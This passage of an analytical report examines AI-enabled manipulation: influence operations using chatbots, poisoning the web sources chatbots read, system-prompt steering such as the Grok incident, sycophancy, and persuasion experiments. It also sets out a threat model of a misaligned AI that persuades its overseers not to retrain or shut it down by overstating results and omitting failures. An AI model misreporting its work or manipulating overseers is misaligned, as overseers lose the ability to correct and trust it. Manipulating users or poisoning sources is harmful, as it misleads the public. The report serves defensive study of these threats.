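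Article 5 would probably not prohibit the sponsored reply, because a changed opinion about a tax is unlikely to count as significant harm. A regulator might well call the technique deceptive, though, since the Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. If the sponsor instead sold a risky investment and the chatbot used the same technique on a retired man who then lost his savings, the prohibition could apply because of the greater harm.

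### Three objections

These definitions compare a person under manipulation with the same person without it. El-Sayed and colleagues write of degraded decision-making, and the Commission writes of a substantially reduced ability to decide. Neither definition requires that the person's reasoning was entirely free to begin with, so both can apply even though nobody fully controls their own beliefs and psychologists have shown that people rely heavily on mental shortcuts.

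Another objection is that selected truths may mislead people more than lies do. A fact-checker can catch a lie, but would find nothing false in the sponsored reply. Suppose the voter wants to know whether the tax would leave a typical household better off, and starts at even odds. There are ten relevant and independent facts. Five are favourable and each double the odds, and the other five each halve them. All ten would leave her at even odds, but the five favourable ones alone take her to 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent. Her only mistake is to take those five for a fair sample, because the chatbot has concealed its selection. If she had known that it would report only favourable facts, she would have changed her view much less, because it could probably have found five whether or not the tax was a good idea.

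Language models slant true information even when they aren't told to leave anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts in each of 160 scenarios. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution with a stated goal, such as raising enrolment. Given a goal, the models still included nearly all the facts. The most selective one, Llama 3.1 8B, in effect dropped one more unfavourable fact in about every eleven summaries. The order and wording changed more. For example, a cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". GPT-5.4's wording shifted by the equivalent of about one fact in five going from neutral to favourable. Giannouris and colleagues scored the summaries and not their effect on readers, so the study doesn't show whether selected truths mislead more than lies. But a defender who checks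 only for false or missing facts would overlook most of the slant.

Choosing what to tell people should not always count as an attack. Defence lawyers and the writers of campaign leaflets do this, but their audiences know which side they are on and can allow for it.

The third objection concerns intent. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a widely used philosophical definition of manipulation as influencing someone "intentionally and covertly", but it is unclear what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything. A model might learn to flatter or frighten people, without anyone having planned it, because its training rewarded replies that users rated highly. One solution is to define intent by function. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a definition on which a system intends a behaviour if observers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour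 affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, but someone still has to interpret the system's workings.

Another solution is not to require intent. The 2024 definition of manipulation covers replies *likely* to change minds in certain ways, and Article 5 covers effects as well as aims. The Commission says that the prohibition can apply even if no human meant the system to manipulate, but that it does not apply to incidental behaviour if the provider took suitable precautions. That seems right for a defender, though intent matters more to a court deciding whom to punish. If the slant towards the tax had come from training rather than from a sponsor, the voter would still read the same five facts and need the same protection.

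### Choosing a criterion

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Defenders mostly can't observe incentives or intent, so the table compares four criteria that are more practical, using the tax reply as a test.

| Criterion | Is the sponsored tax reply an attack? | What a defender can measure | What it misses |
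|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | No | Share of checkable statements that are false | Slanted selection, order and wording |
| Covertness | Yes | Whether the speaker, sponsor and goal are disclosed, and how disclosure changes the effect | Open influence that people still fail to resist |
| Bypassed reasoning | Disputed | Use of listed techniques, and the quality of later decisions | Techniques not on the list |
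| Harm | Probably not | Money lost, injury and illness | Small shifts in many people |

Falsity is usually the easiest test to check, and it works well for impostors and invented news such as the Emulex press release. It helps little with opinions.

Bypassed reasoning comes closest to what most people mean by manipulation, but it is the hardest to observe. Researchers usually check the text for a list of techniques instead. When Shen and colleagues applied four existing detection methods to conversations between a chatbot and 1,035 people, the scores did not track how much people's beliefs had changed. Such a method might flag a clumsy attempt to frighten someone and miss calm, effective manipulation.

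Researchers can test covertness by experiment, without deciding whether the tax is a good idea. They could show one group the sponsored reply as it stands and another group the same reply with the sponsor's name and instructions above it. If support for the tax rose by 6 points in the first group and 2 in the second, both compared with a control group, then 4 of the 6 points would depend on concealment.

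Disclosure doesn't always protect people, though. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites an earlier study in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. In the experiment just described, such influence would seem to depend little on concealment and might look harmless. By contrast, the Commission describes an app that teaches a language by subliminal means to people who know about the method and have agreed to it. The app works below their awareness but hides nothing from them, so it would be odd to call it an attack.

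No single criterion suits every defence. Falsity and harm are usually enough for defending against fraud, because victims agree that they were deceived and can count what they lost. For political opinion, covertness is a better starting point because a defender can apply it without deciding who is right, which matters most when the defender is a government. The defender can then use harm to help decide which covert influences to deal with first. Under the covertness criterion, the association's chatbot is attacking voters even if the tax would be good for them, but a chatbot that openly campaigns for the tax with the same five facts is not.

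## Describing the attacker

A defender who treats hidden influence as an attack must decide which attackers to prepare for, since training staff to question a suspicious video call does not protect them from a slanted chatbot. Computer-security engineers begin with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, which channel they use and what they want to achieve.

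### A threat model for belief

Researchers who study influence operations often sort them by actor, behaviour and content. According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, researchers from Georgetown University, Stanford University and OpenAI predicted in January 2023 that generative AI would change all three, partly by bringing in new actors and encouraging them to outsource the work. When planning a defence, it also helps defenders to know what the attacker lacks. AI has made text very cheap to produce, which helps an attacker who lacks writers much more than one who lacks readers.

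OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one campaign in enough detail to construct a complete threat model. Its operators, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write comments and create images that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills.

| Field | What to write down | The data-centre campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who does the work and who pays | Probably staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients |
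| Goal | The change the attacker wants in belief, behaviour or conversation | Turning Americans against data centres and AI |
| Access to the target | Why the attacker can reach these people | Anyone can open an account and post |
| Channel | Where the message arrives | Mainly comments and images on X |
| Resources | Money, staff, tools and data | ChatGPT, software to hide the users' location, invented American identities |
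| Chief bottleneck | What limits the attacker most | Readers, since most posts drew little or no response |
| Observable traces | What a defender could notice | Prompts in Chinese, and internal work reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to polish |

The operators linked to genuine news stories and exploited a worry that many Americans already had. Their false identities make this an attack under the covertness criterion, even though a fact-checker might have found little to correct. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres, so its view of the campaign's significance calls for some caution. Even so, OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

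Influence operations can have goals other than changing opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and mostly try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University therefore followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign known for fake videos. An opinion survey might find no effect from such a campaign even if the campaign had achieved its aim.

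### Covert operators with AI-written accounts

People who run fake accounts by hand need writers and translators, and have to remember what each invented person has said. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI agents to take over much of this work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

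Detectors usually look for accounts that behave too much alike, and a swarm could avoid that pattern. It could also run millions of small tests to find which messages work, and post the same view in many communities through accounts that seem unconnected. Readers might then mistake one operator's opinion for a consensus.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter campaign in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, and they think AI could overcome some limits of such human-run operations.

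Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, describe swarms of AI agents as still at an early stage. They cite a simulated social network in which 500 agents coordinated on their own to promote a political candidate. The simulation is evidence that agents can organise a campaign, but it can't establish that real voters would respond.

University of Zurich researchers tested AI accounts that posed as people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a point to any comment that changes their view. Over four months, the accounts posted more than 1,000 comments. Yin and Heng recount that each account had an invented backstory tailored to what the AI had inferred about users' lives, and that one comment claimed to come from a survivor of statutory rape. The AI comments scored far higher than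 those of nearly all human commenters, and users did not detect that AI had written them. When the experiment became public, users objected that they had never consented, and some sent the researchers threatening letters.

The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed than that they can change a population's beliefs. Users of this forum had asked to hear counterarguments, so the accounts had an attentive audience, which most influence operations lack. Users also awarded the points based on their own judgement that their view had changed, and the experiment had no control group or later check on whether the change lasted.

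State and commercial operators already use chatbots, often for office work as well as propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. One operator in the Central African Republic used it to write pro-Russian stories for a local radio station. The operator also had it draft criteria for scoring employees' articles and staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to write manuals for what they called "cognitive warfare".

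Other operators sold influence to clients, in line with the 2023 prediction about outsourcing. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 invented news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A company in Istanbul sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts and voter data for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies.

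Neither company found much of an audience. Anthropic rated both operations Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content travels, from one to six. Category Two means that content appeared on several platforms but didn't spread into genuine communities. The Central African operation reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Even a high rating doesn't show that the content changed anyone's mind.

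Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found a similar contrast among fake Russian and Chinese accounts. The typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers, and these accounts averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. That is at least 50 times the typical rate, although some of the responses came from other fake accounts. It is harder to use AI to gain followers than to write more posts.

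Some operators try to borrow credibility instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed experts, including some of the council's own, who had never agreed to be listed. The institute rejected such allegations when Le Monde published them, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

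The operation's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", a clue to the operation's origin. "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests machine translation. Individual posts drew few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

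These operations have some features of a swarm, such as lasting identities and a varied tone, but they don't meet the full definition. LKM's sites were exposed because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, the kind of pattern that older detectors are designed to catch.

The companies' reports may also give a misleading picture of attackers in general. AI developers see only what people do with their own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid this monitoring. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so the operations' small reach is weak evidence about what they would have achieved if left alone.

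In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) separates the claim that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns from the claim that those campaigns influence public opinion, which remains in question. People often conflate the two, but the evidence from 2026 supports the first much better than the second.

Governments are still preparing for larger operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy is using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reports US interest in acquiring similar technology for overseas propaganda. Defenders should plan for such capabilities, although a government's interest in buying them doesn't show that they work.

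### A developer or government that steers a chatbot

Someone who controls a popular chatbot already has an audience. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. No such genocide is taking place. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

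An employee, an owner or a government with power over the company could carry out this attack with very little money or labour. The main difficulty is keeping the change secret. People noticed the Grok instruction within hours because it affected so many unrelated answers. A more careful attacker could have limited it to questions about South Africa and asked for a slight slant, much like the industry association with its tax facts. Each user would then have seen one plausible answer and had nothing to compare it with.

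Researchers could look for a slant in chatbots' answers by asking several chatbots the same questions many times. Publishing the system prompt would expose any slant written there as an instruction, but not one the developer had introduced in post-training. Experimenters have measured how far covert steering moves people who agree to take part in a study, but researchers don't know how often anyone secretly steers a public chatbot. Some governments steer chatbots openly. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

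### Source poisoning

An outsider who can't change a chatbot's instructions can still influence what it reads. Developers train models on text from the web, so a story that appears on enough sites may influence the next model. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a single page might be enough to influence their answers within hours instead of months.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, seems to be trying the first route. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are mainly meant for the programs that collect text for language models, because the network copies articles across hundreds of domains, its pages are awkward to use and few people visit them. This inference seems likely to be right, though an incompetent attempt to attract human readers might look much the same.

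The Hanover Institute for Public Policy left clearer evidence of its purpose. Its website resembles that of an American think tank, and on 6 August 2026 it began publishing unsigned reports about Israel, the Palestinians and antisemitism. It published at least 100 in little more than a week, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Many of the titles are questions that someone might ask a chatbot.

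404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* traced the site to Piro, an American firm working for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Two invoices for Piro's services came to $1 million. The site includes a file that helps language models read it, and Piro advertises a service for shaping chatbots' answers. AI-detection programs classified every article the two outlets tested as AI-written, although such programs can make mistakes.

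Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is a study of the language in popular videos. The institute's website says it leaves out researchers' names because findings should stand on their sources and because the subject attracts harassment. Some of its reports contradict positions of the Israeli government. A notice at the foot of each page names the firm responsible, which also files copies with the US Justice Department. Piro's co-founder described the work as putting accurate, sourced facts on the public record and countering misinformation.

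A careful visitor to the site can therefore find out who is behind it. But someone who asks a chatbot about Gaza may receive the institute's figures without that notice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity cited Hanover material in reply to neutral questions. Under the covertness criterion, a disclosed publication can become hidden influence if the chatbot omits the disclosure.

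Attackers can rehearse source poisoning more easily than persuading a person. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes nine other websites that digital strategists built for Israel. The team made an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites' content. Like the simulated people in Dezfouli's experiments, the imitation let them practise in private, and it probably resembled real AI platforms more closely than the simulated people resembled real people.

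A chatbot can also spread a false story when nobody has deliberately targeted it. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. No authoritative source had yet rebutted it, a gap that researchers call a data void. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

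The main difficulty for someone poisoning sources is getting a chatbot to choose their page over others, which is easiest when there are few others. Testers have seen chatbots cite and repeat such material, but the tests don't show whether users believed it. Any lasting effect on trained models is less certain. Rickli and Knappe cite a study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model, but that differs from changing what the model tells ordinary users about a war.

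### Impersonation fraud

A fraudster may need to convince only one person. In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations, of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25.6 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

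The attackers had to choose an employee with authority to make payments, imitate people the employee trusted, and keep the employee from checking through another channel until the money had gone. The last step was probably the main obstacle, because one phone call to the real finance chief could have exposed them. A fraud of this kind also leaves a trail of messages, recordings and bank transfers.

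AI also helps with slower, much less technical frauds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) recalls a "pig butchering" scam, in which a fraudster gradually wins someone's trust and then steals their money. The group often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. ChatGPT helped such groups write messages that might sound more engaging and less obviously foreign. Investigators have observed both convincing impersonation and AI-written approaches to carefully chosen victims. It is reasonable to project from these cases a system that finds victims, talks to thousands of them and collects the money with almost no human help.

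### Harm without an attacker

Some influence harms people without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

A model that agrees too readily can reinforce a user's unfounded beliefs over a long conversation. Suppose a user suspects that his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot treats the suspicion as plausible. He returns with more "evidence", the chatbot builds on what both have already written, and neither checks the suspicion against anything outside the conversation. Journalists call severe cases "AI psychosis", though this is not a medical diagnosis. Yin and Heng write that hospitals have received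 their first such patients. They also cite a finding that 25 per cent of young adults think AI could replace real-life romantic relationships, which suggests that these people are open to depending on AI more than that they already do.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made ill, because some would have become ill anyway, and loneliness or early illness may lead people to spend more time with a chatbot. Case reports can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but estimating how often chatbots cause delusions requires a comparison with similar people who did not use them.

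In the threat model, a training process takes the place of the actor, and a company's interest in keeping users takes the place of the goal. Access is easy because people start the conversations themselves and may share their worries freely. The best evidence may be in the developer's logs, such as very long sessions and steadily growing agreement. Some fear that more capable models will affect people who now seem resilient, but this is a projection.

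### A misaligned AI and its overseers

The attacker could also be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might try to persuade people not to retrain it, restrict it or shut it down. It would have unusually good access to its overseers, who read its reports and may rely on it to explain work that they can't check themselves. It might overstate a test result, leave out a failure or argue that a restriction is unnecessary, without addressing the public.

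A model trying to win over its overseers for its own ends would need to convince only a few people, but they would be experts who expect mistakes and may have other evidence. Its main obstacle would be independent checking, and the clearest signs of the attempt would be differences between its account and the logs of what it did. Models do sometimes give false accounts of their work, but these can result from ordinary errors or from training that rewards appearing to succeed. A sustained effort to win over overseers remains a projection.

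### The six threat models

| Attacker | Goal | Access and channel | Resources | Chief bottleneck | Traces | Observed and projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert operator | Change opinions or topics of conversation | Open platforms, through fake accounts and news sites | Cheap AI text, staff, paying clients | Genuine readers | Coordinated posting, translation errors, chatbot logs | Observed: AI-assisted operations, mostly with small reach. Projected: adaptive swarms that shift public opinion |
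| Developer or government | Favour a view or interest | Existing users, through a chatbot's answers | Control of prompts or post-training | Secrecy | Odd or consistently slanted answers | Observed: Grok's clumsy instruction, open state rules. Projected: subtle, widespread steering |
| Source poisoner | Place a story in chatbots' answers | Web pages that models read | Websites, AI text, imitation systems for practice | Selection over competing sources | Copied articles, files for AI systems, citations | Observed: chatbots repeating planted material. Projected: lasting changes to models and to users' beliefs |
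| Impersonator | Money | A chosen victim, through messages and calls | Personal details, deepfakes | The victim checking elsewhere | Transfers, recordings, victims' reports | Observed: large individual losses. Projected: almost fully automated fraud |
| No attacker | None, though training may reward approval | Willing users, in long conversations | Users' trust and time | Users' other relationships and outside checks | Long sessions, growing agreement, medical records | Observed: flattery, and delusions that chatbots encouraged. Projected: harm to many people who now seem resilient |
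| Misaligned AI | Avoid correction or gain freedom to act | Overseers, through reports and advice | Knowledge of its own work and of its overseers | Independent checks | Conflicts between reports and logs | Observed: false accounts of work, with unclear causes. Projected: deliberate persuasion of overseers |

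## Measuring how far AI can move beliefs in experiments

People who run covert influence campaigns struggle to find an audience, while the developer of a popular chatbot already has one. Experimenters pay people to talk with an AI to measure how much it can change their beliefs once it has their attention.

### Choices within the standard experiment

Most studies follow the pattern of the tax example. People rate a statement before and after a conversation with an AI instructed to persuade them, while a control group talks about something else. Researchers can vary every part of this procedure, and some variations greatly change how much persuasion they measure.

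The measured effect depends partly on what the control group does. If the control group has a chat about gardening, the effect includes everything the AI's argument achieved. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments, so their results measure only what a conversation adds to reading. In their health studies, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbot had its weakest results in those studies.

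The size of a measured effect also depends on how answers are scored. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) collected answers on a five-point scale, then counted each person as a supporter or not. If ten people in a hundred moved from neutral to mild agreement, the effect would be 10 percentage points by that count. If the five answers were instead scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the same movement would raise the average by only 2.5 points.

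Researchers also choose whom the AI tries to persuade. Someone who already supports the tax at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so a study limited to opponents will usually find larger effects. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues always had the AI argue against the person's existing view.

Most researchers ask people to rate their belief again within minutes, when the argument is fresh and some may want to please the experimenter. A survey months later is a better test of whether anyone changed their mind, but it costs more and many people don't come back for it.

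### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest set of experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned which model each person talked to, which strategy the model used and whether it had any information about the person. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Only 2 to 4 per cent of people dropped out after assignment, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their mind.

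A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), reported that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results may differ because a smaller experiment can easily miss a 3-point gap.

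Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the post-training between them, so that change apparently had a larger effect than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

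Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51 per cent. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect. Choosing replies with the reward model added only about 0.6 points on average to the big commercial models.

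This matters for the threat models because a group with modest resources could do the same on its own computers, where no AI company would see it. But the group would need many conversations with measured results, which are harder to get than the model.

Prompting took even fewer resources. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. One that was also told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27 per cent more. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

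Personalisation, which worries many writers on influence operations, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The researchers gave models the person's starting attitude and reasons, and in some tests nine further details such as age, party and trust in AI. An assistant that someone consults every day may know far more about them. The "unpersonalised" chatbots could still adapt to what people told them during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the added effect of having information about the person beforehand.

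### Information density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these differences to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. They used one AI model to extract 466,769 claims and another to check them against the web. The results agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

Models made more claims under the strategies that persuaded people more. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions. But the researchers randomised the strategy, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or write longer replies, so the pattern supports the explanation that more claims make a model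 more persuasive, but doesn't rule out these other causes.

Claims tended to be less accurate when the AI was more persuasive. The checkers rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

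The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. A defender who removed every falsehood might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect in place, as in the example of the five true facts about the tax.

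Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the strongest combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who were initially opposed, it was 26.5. The AI made 22 claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The 15.9-point effect is the closest of these results to the worst case that robustness engineers look for. But the search covered only combinations the researchers had already built, so a determined attacker might do better.

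Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published the same week. Brief chats with an AI moved potential voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which suggests that forewarning alone doesn't remove the effect. Facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about personality (Nature Asia, 2025). In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Telling a model to be truthful may therefore work less well when it argues for one side than for the other.

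### AI against skilled persuaders

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how far people can move beliefs in the same conditions. Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign advertising. Their first experiment, in August 2025, measured Americans' support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. A video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the policy raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, but less informative about whether AI is more skilled at persuasion, because the conversations ran to a median of seven turns and the AI wrote about 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most.

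Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human and AI persuaders using the same chat interface. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the persuaders chatted with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three, the partner argued for one of ten UK policies. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to provide information.

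| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
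| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

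The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits in place, the AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

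The AI therefore won by delivering more material. When limited to human length and speed, it argued no better than the best-prepared people. The test limited both together, so it's unclear which mattered more. The chat window may also have widened the gap. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers might come closer to the AI.

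In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they report, though the sums were small. The canvassers were also working outside their usual setting, where donors can see and hear them.

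### The effect ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners back, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the same issues again, half of them at least ten months after the conversation. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

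In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The later experiments found about a seventh remaining after a median of ten months. The two sets of experiments used different people, models and issues, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how fast the effect declines.

The researchers argue that an effect still present months later can't come only from inattention or a wish to please. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 points that disappeared was a change of mind that faded and how much was politeness. The researchers also published a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, which leaves somewhat more room for chance findings.

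How much the decline helps a defender depends on how long the attacker needs the belief to last. A fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money has gone, and someone trying to sway an election could act in the final week. An attacker who wants to permanently change a country's views on a tax would have to persuade people repeatedly. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

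### Manipulative techniques and their effects

A change in belief doesn't show how the AI produced it, so Akbulut and colleagues measured how prone a model is to manipulate separately from how effective it is. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Afterwards they could act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus on their investment plan.

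In both conditions the researchers gave the model a hidden goal. They instructed it to use manipulative techniques in the first and not to deceive anyone in the second. An AI judge found at least one of the eight listed techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies in the first condition and 8.8 per cent in the second. These figures cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated the judge only on those. Both versions changed more minds on policy than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two.

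One likely reason is that the techniques had opposite effects. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more often when the model disparaged some group or encouraged them to distrust their surroundings. The total count of techniques can therefore rise while the overall effect stays flat. These associations were weak, and cause and effect might be reversed, since a model may appeal to guilt because it is already losing the argument. Another possible reason is that most of the persuasion came from the facts and reasons common to both conditions, which would fit the findings on information density.

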